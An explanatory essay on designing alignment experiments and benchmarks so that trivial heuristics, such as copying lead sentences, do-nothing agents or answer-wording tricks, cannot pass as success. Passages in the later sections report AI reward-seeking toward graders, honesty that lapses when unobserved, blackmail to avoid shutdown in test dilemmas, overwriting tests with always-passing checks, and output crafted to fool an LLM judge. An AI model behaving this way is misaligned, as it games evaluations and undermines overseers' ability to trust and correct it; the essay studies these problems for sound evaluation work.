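# Choosing tasks for alignment experiments so that trivial heuristics cannot pass as success

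## Why a high score may not show that a model learned the objective

Alignment researchers often train or test a model on a task and take a high score as a sign that it learned what they wanted it to learn. This inference fails when a much simpler rule earns the same score. For example, *Get To The Point* (2017) trained models on a few hundred thousand news articles and scored their summaries by overlap with human-written ones. Its best model improved on earlier systems of its type and scored 39.5, but a rule that copies the first three sentences of each article scored 40.3. Copying three sentences takes no understanding of the article, so the model's score cannot by itself show that the model has any.

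The risk that a high score reflects a trivial heuristic depends mostly on the task. A one-line rule comes close to the best score anyone has reached on some tasks but scores very poorly on others.

### The parts of an alignment experiment

An alignment experiment has a model, a task, a training signal, a score and a claim. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), a study from the AI company OpenAI, includes all five. The models were language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The task was to summarise a post from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the training signal, the researchers paid people to choose the better of two summaries and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjusted the first model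 to raise the reward model's rating of its summaries. The score was the share of posts on which people preferred the model's summary to the one the post's author had written, 61% for the smaller model. The claim was that training on human preferences produces better summaries and, more broadly, brings a model's behaviour closer to what people want.

The intended objective is what the designers want the model to learn or do, as distinct from what the score rewards. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that faithfully convey a post to someone who can read only the summary, but training rewarded summaries that the reward model scored highly. The two overlap a good deal, but nothing guarantees that they coincide.

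Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality tests. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score is evidence for a claim about what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models, tracing each from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and finally a claim. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The study covered benchmarks rather than training experiments, but inferring what a model learned from its score relies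 on the same chain of steps.

### Rules that agree on every test item

This kind of score depends only on the answers a model gives, so two rules that give the same answer on every test item get the same score. Grading the answers differently won't distinguish the rules, and neither will adding more items on which they agree.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore solve the task: look at the shape, count the white pixels, or check the position. The network did very well on test pictures made in the same way, but that result could not show which rule it had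 learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned the position.

A similar limit applies when two rules rarely disagree. If the score is the percentage of correct answers, rules that differ on 2% of the items can differ by at most two points. On a test of 1,000 items, sampling error alone moves a score near 90% by about a point in either direction, so a gap that small is easy to miss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a paper on agents that play simple maze games, names two kinds of level. If the designers want a mouse to reach the cheese, a level with the cheese in the corner is "non-distinguishing", because a mouse that just heads for the corner earns the same reward. A level with the cheese elsewhere is "distinguishing", and only levels of this kind give evidence about which goal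 the mouse learned.

A training procedure that responds only to the score may miss the intended rule, even when that rule would score as well as any other. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data (data kept back from training). They trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random elements of training. The models scored similarly on ordinary held-out data but behaved differently on specially designed stress tests.

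Earlier training can also affect which rule a model learns. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained two models based on different written specifications of values, then fine-tuned (further trained) both on identical data about cheese preferences. Each model then extended its own specification's values to unrelated matters such as art, transport and political opinions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives some reason to expect the unintended rule to have an advantage. It argues that proxies, goals that are merely correlated with the intended one during training, tend to be easier to learn.

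### Heuristics, baselines and ceilings

The star-and-moon pictures show the difference between a trivial heuristic and a shortcut. A trivial heuristic is a simple rule, written by hand or fitted to part of the input, that ignores what the task is meant to test. "Top right or bottom left means star" is one, and it can be scored without training a network. A shortcut is a feature or rule that a trained model relies on and that lets it score highly without learning the intended objective. The position rule became a shortcut when the network learned it. A high-scoring heuristic shows that a shortcut is available, but not whether a given model uses it.

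A baseline is the score of a simpler method, which researchers report for comparison. The usual baselines, random guessing or always giving the most frequent answer, are weak. An invented year of rain forecasts on *Forecast verification*, a website that meteorologists maintain, shows how much the choice matters. The forecasts are right on 304 days out of 365, or 83%. Random guesses with the same number of "rain" days would be right on about 209 days, so the forecasts achieve 61% of the possible improvement over chance. But 260 of the days were dry, so predicting no rain every day would have scored 71%. The forecasts achieve only 42% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

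Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference in skill scores*, noted that meteorologists generally agreed that forecasts should be scored against the most accurate naive method. A weighted mix of the long-term average and the latest observation is more accurate than either alone. This had been known for some thirty years but had little effect on how people scored forecasts. Using the mix as the reference would have lowered many of the reported scores.

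People who test language models often try several prompts on the same small set of items and keep the best result. That result should be compared with the best of several random guessers. On 100 yes-or-no items, one guesser averages 50 correct, while the best of ten averages nearly 58. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, made this correction for six models on 16 tasks, and more than 20% of the results that had beaten ordinary chance did not beat the stronger baseline. A model that does beat it may still be using a trivial heuristic, so its score should be compared with that of the best trivial heuristic anyone can find. Finding one takes some searching, since there is no list of all the simple rules.

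A task also has a ceiling, the best score attainable given errors in its labels (the answers that the dataset counts as correct). *TamilEOT* (2026), a paper on detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates the ceiling for its task. The labels came with two independent indications of the right answer. A listener found the labels 99.3% accurate where these indications agreed, which was on 62.3% of the test clips, and 93.5% accurate where they disagreed. The weighted average is 97.1%, and a model that scored much higher would have to be reproducing the labellers' mistakes. The estimate is rough because it rests on one listener and 197 clips.

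Headroom is the distance between the best trivial heuristic's score and the ceiling. *TamilEOT* instead measures headroom from the best model's score of 86.1%, which gives the room left for a better model rather than the room above a trivial rule. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides the numbers needed to calculate headroom for a widely used dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. A model has to sort the pages into 16 equally common categories, so chance is about 6%. Most pages carry an identification code from the litigation, and a classifier given only features of the codes is right 69% of the time. About 10.5% of the labels are wrong, so the ceiling is roughly 89.5%, the score of a model that always named the correct category. The headroom is therefore about 20 points, although it would seem to be 83 if measured from chance.

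The best published score on this dataset is 98.8%, well above that ceiling. A model can only score that high by reproducing most of the wrong labels. Duplicates are one way it can do this, because about 35% of the test pages have a near-copy among the training pages.

### The adjusted score

Let *s* be the model's score, *t* the score of the best trivial heuristic and *c* the ceiling. The adjusted score is

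(*s* − *t*) / (*c* − *t*)

which is the share of the headroom that the model covers. It is 0 for a model no better than the heuristic, 1 for a model at the ceiling, and negative for a model that does worse than the heuristic. Meteorologists use the same formula under the name of skill score, with a reference forecast in place of the heuristic and a perfect score in place of the ceiling.

In an invented example, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Chance is 33 with these three possible answers, the best heuristic scores 67, the model scores 90, and the ceiling is 100. The model's score covers (90 − 33)/(100 − 33) = 57/67, or 85%, of the gap between chance and the ceiling, but (90 − 67)/(100 − 67) = 23/33, or 70%, of the gap between the heuristic and the ceiling.

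The 70% figure depends on how thorough the search for heuristics was. If somebody later finds a rule that scores 80, the figure drops to 50%, and for a model below the ceiling, any better heuristic lowers it further. Overestimating the ceiling makes the figure too low. If bad labels put the true ceiling at 95, the model has closed 82% of the gap. When the heuristic scores close to the ceiling, small changes in the model's score change the figure a lot. With a heuristic at 88 and a ceiling at 92, a model that goes from 89 to 90 doubles its adjusted score from 25% to 50%. A value above 100% is a warning sign. The tobacco documents give (98.8 − 69)/(89.5 − 69), or about 145%.

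The formula also doesn't show how the model answered the items that the heuristic gets right. Suppose the invented test has 100 items, of which the heuristic gets 67. One model might do the task as intended with 90% accuracy on every kind of item, and so get about 60 of those 67 and 30 of the other 33. Another might use the heuristic for all 67 and get 23 of the rest some other way, perhaps through a second shortcut that nobody has thought of. Both score 90, and both have an adjusted score of 70%. Reporting the two groups of items separately would reveal the difference in this example, but not in general, because a model that really does the task may also get all 67 right, particularly if those items are the easy ones. A score of 90 does rule out that the model applies only the heuristic.

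Finding out whether a model uses a heuristic requires an intervention. Larson and Leach erased the identification codes from the page images. The accuracy of Donut, a published model, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%, so it had relied on the codes. Models they retrained on corrected labels lost at most 1.5 points. Neither result could have been predicted from the codes' 69%. The true reliance may be larger, because erasing a code leaves a blank patch whose size and position still carry some information.

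### Claims about scores and claims about what a model learned

For many purposes, it doesn't matter much whether a model learned the objective. A publisher that wants short summaries for its website needs to know whether future summaries will be as good as the ones in the test. If future articles resemble the test articles, the publisher can judge this from the score, whatever rule the model follows. And if copying three sentences from each article serves readers equally well, the publisher can save the cost of a model.

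An alignment claim is about what a model learned, and it can be false even when the model scores well. Researchers want to say that a model has learned to be honest, or to follow its designers' intentions, because they want to predict what it will do in untested situations, including ones where nobody can check its work. Geirhos and colleagues pass on an anecdote about rats in a maze that appeared to tell subtle shades of colour apart, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were choosing the right walls by smelling the paint, and could not see the colour differences that the experiment was meant to test.

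AI models can also work out what the grader rewards and do that, a shortcut with no close counterpart in the maze. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a small example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward an even one. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

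For a more systematic test, the researchers took saved stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, from before any safety training. They trained two copies of each stage, one on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in the other the roles are reversed. They gave the models a job that required breaking an explicit promise. The choice of documents had little effect on how honestly the early-stage model behaved but a large effect on the late-stage model. A model like the late-stage one may do well on an honesty test because it infers that the test rewards honesty. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a high score therefore can't be used to distinguish an honest model from one whose honesty may lapse once it believes that nobody is grading.

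A model's score may not reflect what it has learned even when the model does not reason about graders. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The starting version misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar scenes in which the assistant behaved well reduced this to 15%. When the assistant in the scenes also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of that data it fell to about 1%.

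Training on scenes that closely resembled the test almost eliminated misbehaviour on the test, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, it did as well on the test as a model trained on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenes, and better on the audits. They objected that training on test-like scenes makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

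## Scores earned by fixed rules: opening sentences, constant answers and agents that do nothing

The easiest way to find out whether a task has a trivial solution is to write one and score it. This takes no training and often no model. News summarization researchers have done this for decades because copying the start of an article is surprisingly hard to beat.

### Copying the start of a news article

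Journalists usually put the main facts first, so a program that copies an article's opening sentences captures much of what a human summary would contain. It does especially well on ROUGE, the usual automatic score, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The summary "the storm missed the coast" means the opposite of the reference "the storm hit the coast", but it contains four of the reference's five words and two of its four pairs.

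Lead-3, the rule that copies an article's first three sentences, beat the best model in *Get To The Point* on the CNN/Daily Mail article collection. Two years later, newer systems were only slightly ahead of it. In *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization via Multi-Stage Training*, Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) compared lead-3 with several systems that build a summary by picking sentences from the article. Lead-3 scored 40.1 on ROUGE-1, and BanditSum, the best of the existing systems, scored 41.7. Picking the three sentences that best match each reference summary would score 56.5, so BanditSum closed only about 10% of the gap between lead-3 and that score. About 70% of the sentences BanditSum picked were also in the lead-3 summary.

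News is an unusually bad case. Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé trained sentence-picking networks on six collections of text for *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization* (2018). They compared the networks' summaries with the opening words of each document, cut to the same length. They also estimated the best possible score by using the reference summary to pick sentences. The table gives their ROUGE-2 scores. Its last column is the adjusted score, with the opening words as the heuristic and the estimated best score as the ceiling.

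| Collection | Opening words | Best network | Estimated ceiling | Share of headroom covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 24.4 | 25.6 | 36.2 | 10% |
| DUC 2002 news | 21.5 | 23.1 | 31.8 | 16% |
| New York Times news | 32.3 | 35.9 | 48.9 | 22% |
| Personal stories from Reddit | 10.9 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 51% |
| Medical articles | 9.3 | 17.7 | 25.0 | 54% |
| Office meetings | 2.0 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 61% |

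The figures for stories and meetings are rough because the test sets contain only 48 stories and 20 meetings. Still, networks of the same design covered less than a quarter of the headroom on news and at least half on every other kind of text.

On CNN/Daily Mail, 58% of the sentences that one summarization network selected were also in the article's opening. Blanking out every noun in the articles lowered another network's score only from 25.4 to 25.3. To test whether the networks had learned more than where an article starts, Kedzie and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each training article and then tested on articles in their normal order. The score fell from 25.6 to 21.7, well below the 24.4 for copying the opening, and the overlap with the opening fell to 35%. On Reddit stories, the overlap before shuffling was about as high as on news, but shuffling lowered the score by only 0.1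 points. High overlap is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model relies on sentence position.

Grenander and colleagues trained BanditSum on articles with the sentences in reverse order to check whether the drop came from shuffling destroying an article's flow. Reversed articles also flow badly, but the model averaged 33.6 across the three ROUGE scores on other reversed articles, almost the same as the 33.9 for a model trained and tested on normal ones. The reverse-trained model averaged only 21.4 on normal articles, because each model had learned which end of the article to copy from. A model trained on randomly ordered sentences scored about 30 on every version, so it did worse on normal articles than lead-3, which scored 32.7.

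The rule does much better on some articles than on others, which an average over all articles doesn't show. In one cricket report, the first three sentences match the reference almost word for word. Another article opens with questions about standing up for your beliefs, but its reference summary is about an Indiana pizzeria that closed after an online threat. Grenander and colleagues selected the 100 test articles whose key sentences come earliest and the 100 where they come latest. On the early group, lead-3 averaged 46.2 and beat every system. On the late group, it averaged 20.2 and BanditSum did little better at 21.6, although the best three sentences would have scored 42.2. These scores measure overlap with a reference, and human readers may rank the summaries differently.

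In 2018, Shashi Narayan and colleagues built XSum, a summarization dataset on which copying an article's opening scores poorly. They took BBC articles that begin with a one-sentence summary, removed that sentence from the article and used it as the reference summary. A high score on such a dataset is more informative, but switching to it doesn't fix a model that has already learned the shortcut. *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that a model trained on CNN/Daily Mail was still strongly biased toward sentences from the first tenth of the article when tested on XSum.

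### Agents that do nothing

Taking no action at all is an even simpler rule, and it earns a surprising number of points on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that the software company Sierra released in June 2024. Each agent is a language model that can call tools. It gets a company's policy and access to a database of bookings or orders, and it talks to a customer played by another model.

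Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, scored an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

τ-bench compares the final state of the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks it also looks for a required piece of text in the agent's replies. But some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, read the fare rules and refuse, which leaves the database as it was. An agent that never replies leaves it as it was too, and if the task requires no particular text, both pass.

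τ-bench also reports how often an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts at the same task. This is meant to reveal unreliable agents, whose scores drop as the number of attempts grows. The do-nothing agent stays at 38% however many attempts there are, because it behaves the same way each time. A second trivial agent, which prints everything in the database, passes 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks, since its output contains whatever text the grader is looking for.

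The GPT-4o agent presumably passed many tasks that required changes to the database, all of which the do-nothing agent fails, so it would be wrong to conclude that GPT-4o was worse than useless. Separate scores for tasks that call for action and tasks that call for refusal would have made this clear. The same problem can arise in safety tests, where the right outcome is often for the agent to leave something alone. An agent too weak or confused to do any damage will pass such a test, as will one that understood why it should refrain.

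Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark builders. Several items concern trivial rules: the correct final state should be complex enough that trivial changes don't produce it, the grader should not reward an agent for listing every possible answer, and the published results should include the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or could not pass even with it, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On WebArena, a test of browsing skills, a model that graded some answers accepted an empty reply wherever the correct answer was "N/A". On SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the test files with a check that always succeeds.

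### Repairs and later audits

Sierra has since corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions in its tasks. Its announcement of a newer version, *𝜏³-Bench*, credits outside audits, especially one by Amazon, for these fixes. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counted revisions to 29 of the 50 airline tasks.

The airline tasks, however, are still scored by the database comparison and the required text. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release added checks by a language model to the retail tasks, although only 40 of the 112 tasks with this type of check gave the model anything to check. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses 50 airline cases, has a model judge whether the agent followed the policy but gives that judgment zero weight in the score. *PolicyGuide* (2026) confirms that the newer τ²-bench still has tasks in which the agent must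 refuse. An agent that does nothing should therefore still pass any airline task that calls for a refusal and requires no particular text. It is unclear how many of the revised tasks fit that description.

The repairs may have left this problem in place partly because people checking benchmarks tend to start from failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes an exercise in which two language models reviewed only failed runs of airline tasks and had to decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Reviewing failed runs can reveal tasks that a good agent fails unfairly, but not tasks that an idle agent passes. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* describes a cleaned-up airline set that keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. Its examples of excluded tasks include wrong answer keys, unclear instructions and impossible dates, but no tasks that were too easy to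 pass.

A script can also nearly match the best models when the software around the model handles most of the task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this when they audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to fetch records page by page from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

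This had two causes. The surrounding software retried failed requests, turned the pages and removed duplicates, which left the model almost nothing to decide. The grader checked the submission's format and its description of itself but did not compare its records with the true ones. An empty data file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and a set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

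Zhang and colleagues then had the models make the decisions and graded the records against the true ones. The scores of the eight models ranged from 0.974, for Claude Fable 5, to 0.000, for two open models, whereas fixing the grader alone had left all the models tied. The zeros are hard to interpret, because a weak model may have made poor decisions or may have failed to copy out a long list of records.

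Some graders have the opposite problem to τ-bench's and give credit for changes that never happen. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent sends a request to change a record, the software replies that the request succeeded but changes nothing, and the grader checks only the request. A fixed rule would not pass, because the request must have the right content. But a reader could easily mistake the score, which counts correct requests, for a count of correctly updated records.

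### Constant answers

Training can itself lead to a constant answer if the scoring favours one. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trained controllers to decide, at points in a τ²-bench conversation, whether an agent should carry on or hand the customer over. The controllers chose the handover at all 6,771 decisions in the test because of how the conversations were scored. The benchmark only scores conversations that the agent or the customer ends, and the researchers had cut the conversations short to try out each option. The handover was the only action that ended a conversation by itself. The researchers concluded that the result could not show whether the controllers were able to choose well. They spotted the problem quickly because they had compared the controllers with the best single fixed action and found a gain of exactly zero.

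Constant answers can also earn high scores from a language model judge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted the same irrelevant response to every instruction in a popular benchmark and achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%. They designed the response to deceive the judge, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would lead a model to the same trick.

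### Picking answers without reading the question

TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. In its original multiple-choice form, each question had one correct answer and usually four or five wrong ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a person or program could often find the correct answer without seeing the question.

One trick is to eliminate any answer that implies another. When asked what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, a model can choose between smoking weed, smoking marijuana, drug use in general and the loss of childhood innocence. The first two mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer. Another trick is to choose the odd one out. On the 256 questions Turner analysed, random guessing would get 22% right and always choosing the odd one out would get 73%. Combining the two tricks would get about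 80%, close to the best published score at the time, 80.8%. Turner later noted that 80% may be slightly too high, because of a logical error in how the first trick had been applied. A program that used a language model to apply the tricks, with the question hidden, got 67%.

These rules are trivial only in that they ignore the question, since applying them still requires recognising a paraphrase. Simpler versions need no model. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a paper on questions about videos, scores rules that choose the longest answer, the shortest, the one that shares the most words with the question, or the one that shares the fewest or most words with the other answers. If several answers tie, the rule gets the fraction of a point it would earn on average by guessing among them.

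Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the benchmark was first meant for answers in the model's own words. It included several paraphrases of each reference answer so that graders could recognise more of the possible replies, and these paraphrases later became competing options. Evans and colleagues released a revised test that pairs one correct answer with one wrong answer of similar length and format, where possible.

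Evans and colleagues also looked for signs that models had been using the tricks. If the extra options gave the answer away, capable models should have scored higher on the old test than on the new one. Nearly all scored higher on the new one, so the researchers concluded that past results were probably valid.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because guessing is right half the time with two options and much less often with five or six. An imaginary model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score 75% on the new test and 61% on the old one. If it instead chose the odd one out whenever it didn't know, and the trick worked 73% of the time, it would score about 87% on the old test, and the comparison would reveal the trick. But if it used the trick on only a third of the questions it didn't know, it would score about 70% on the old test, still below its score on the new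 one. The comparison therefore makes heavy use of the tricks unlikely but doesn't rule out occasional use.

In the revised test, too, an answer's wording hints at whether it is correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier to six features of that wording, such as length, hedging and number of negations. Without seeing the question, it could tell correct answers from wrong ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Negation matters most. According to the project's website, 25% of the correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the wrong ones. If the openings of the two answers in a pair are unrelated, choosing the one that opens with a negation, and guessing when both or neither do, would score about 60%.

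This may not be a flaw. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are about misconceptions, so a true answer should often begin with "no". But they argue that the wording of answers in a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much about which ones are true. They removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, the same classifier is right 52% of the time, and the ranking of 14 open models stays much the same.

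HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot invented answers, has a far bigger giveaway. Namjoo and colleagues found that in its question-answering part, invented answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. An earlier analysis by TurnTrout had already warned against using the benchmark. In it, TurnTrout's colleague Mark Kurzeja found that calling every answer longer than 27 characters invented would be right 93.3% of the time. The problem also affects HaluBench, a later benchmark that took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored only 62.6% on the question-answering task, so it was not applying the length rule consistently. However, training on HaluEval's own examples would reward a model for learning that rule.

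## Summaries trained on human judgments: why researchers changed the dataset

Copying can do well with human judges as well as on ROUGE, which only counts matching words. OpenAI trained summarization models on human judgments in two experiments, published in 2019 and 2020. In the first, the judges preferred lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, to the trained model, and preferred it by a far wider margin to summaries that people had written. For the second, the researchers switched from news to Reddit posts, mainly because simple copying did so well on news. The models were tiny by today's standards, but this problem does not depend on model size.

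### From human choices to a reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They trained one version to summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles and another to summarise posts from TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary of their own. (The name stands for "too long; didn't read".)

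For each text, the model wrote four summaries, and a labeller hired through the company Scale AI picked the best one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which gives every summary *y* of a text *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The scores imply a prediction about the labeller. The probability of picking summary 1 is

exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂) + exp(*r*₃) + exp(*r*₄))

so scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 would give the first summary a 61% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

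The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the summarizer writes a summary, receives a reward and changes in the direction that raises it. The reward was

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*))

Here *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training would write this summary, *ρ*(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the original model, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original. The penalty keeps the text readable. Without it, a model trained to write cheerful story continuations produced strings like "easily easily easily". As the summarizer changed, the researchers collected new labels on its latest output and retrained the reward model 19 times.

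Only the labellers' choices convey the intended objective in this loop. If labellers pick summaries by a simple rule, the reward model will fit that rule, and the summarizer will learn to write summaries that satisfy it.

### A model that learned to copy

After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news and 71% of the time on Reddit posts, although it had no built-in copying mechanism. It was selective about what it copied, since its news summaries began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The original GPT-2 also tended to skip such openings, so Ziegler and colleagues could not establish that the reward model had learned anything more sophisticated than rewarding copying.

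The researchers then had three labellers compare competing summaries of 1,024 texts from each dataset, with the majority choosing the winner for each text. The table gives the percentage of texts that each side won. The "imitation model" is GPT-2 trained on the datasets' own reference summaries. The "combined model" received the same training, followed by training on human feedback.

| Contest | News | Reddit posts |
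|---|---|---|
| Feedback model against imitation model | 80–20 | 97–3 |
| Feedback model against human-written references | 84–16 | 96–4 |
| Feedback model against lead-3 | 40–60 | 45–55 |
| Lead-3 against human-written references | 89–11 | 97–3 |
| Lead-3 against combined model | 85–15 | 75–25 |

The model beat human writers on at least 84% of the texts, and the experiment would have looked like a success if researchers had not also compared the model with lead-3. Despite its expensive training, the model did slightly worse than lead-3, a rule that needs no training. The combined model copied far less, 30% of the time on news and 6% on Reddit, and had the best average ROUGE score of all the trained models, but it lost to lead-3 by a wider margin.

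The comparisons were noisy. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 labels lost 40–60 to one trained on 30,000, which is hard to explain except by chance variation in training or labelling. But noise can't plausibly explain a 97–3 win over the references. A more serious limitation is that the judges came from the same pool of labellers who had supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", because a win shows only that the model satisfies those labellers, who may not have been judging what the researchers cared about.

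### Accurate copies or hasty labellers

One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told labellers to mark down summaries that included information not in the text, but gave no such instruction about copying. They also checked 30 summaries from each dataset for accuracy. On news and Reddit respectively, 29 and 26 of the feedback model's summaries were accurate, compared with 19 and 8 of the imitation model's and 6 and 6 of the original GPT-2's. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined separate sentences into a false statement. A conscientious labeller would therefore often have picked the copied summary, and the reward model would have learned to favour copying.

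That does not explain why labellers preferred lead-3 to summaries written by people. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post announcing the work, the researchers disagreed with the labellers and thought the human-written summaries were accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The researchers suspected that labellers worked quickly by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Spotting a copied sentence takes much less time than checking a paraphrase against the article.

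The agreement figures fit this suspicion, though weakly. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best summary out of four 61% of the time, compared with 46% for two labellers, 38% for a researcher and a labeller, and 25% by chance. (The paper's main text gives 46% for a researcher and a labeller, apparently by mistake, since that is the figure for two labellers.) Labellers who shared a rule that the researchers didn't use would produce this pattern. On a different task, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, labellers agreed with the researchers slightly more than with each other. But the margins of error are up to five points, and the figures cover only summaries from the original GPT-2.

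Nobody watched the labellers work, so we can only infer that they used a hasty rule of choosing copied summaries. The comparisons can't distinguish this rule from real attention to accuracy, because copied summaries were usually the accurate ones in this experiment. Asking labellers to choose between accurate paraphrases and copied sentences that mislead when put together would have distinguished the two.

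Collecting labels during training also made poor labels hard to catch. OpenAI needed each label within about half an hour, and the researchers often didn't notice a drop in label quality until a training run had ended. They proposed collecting labels in large batches instead, and replacing the choice between summaries with a less ambiguous question, such as what is wrong with a given summary.

### Why the second experiment used Reddit

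In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained their models only on Reddit TL;DR posts. They said they did not train on the CNN/Daily Mail news dataset mainly because simple extraction does well on it. They used it only to test how well the models trained on Reddit summarized news. Labellers rated the news summaries from 1 to 7. The last column shows how much higher they rated a system's longer summaries than its shorter ones.

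| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating | Rise in rating per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |
| T5, a Google model trained to summarise news | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on news references | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| The same size of model, trained on feedback about Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |

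These ratings show that the news dataset is a poor test of whether a model has learned to summarise. A model that imitated the references perfectly would be expected to score 5.54, well below the 6.23 for a rule that copies three sentences. If the ceiling is 7, the top of the scale, T5's adjusted score is (5.92 − 6.23)/(7 − 6.23), or about −40%.

The researchers suspected a labelling error and checked 143 of the comparisons between lead-3 and the references by hand. In 20 of them, the labeller had rated lead-3 at least three points higher. In 13 of those 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. CNN/Daily Mail's references are the "highlights" the news sites printed with each story, often written for someone who had already seen the headline, which the dataset does not include. The researchers decided that the labellers had judged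 these cases reasonably.

The researchers found added information in ten of the 143 references (7%), though they looked for it only in the 20 extreme cases. This casts some doubt on the 2019 view that the references were accurate, although that could still be true of most of them. Some of the labellers' choices that looked hasty in 2019 may have been correct, because the instructions explicitly told them to penalise information that was not in the article.

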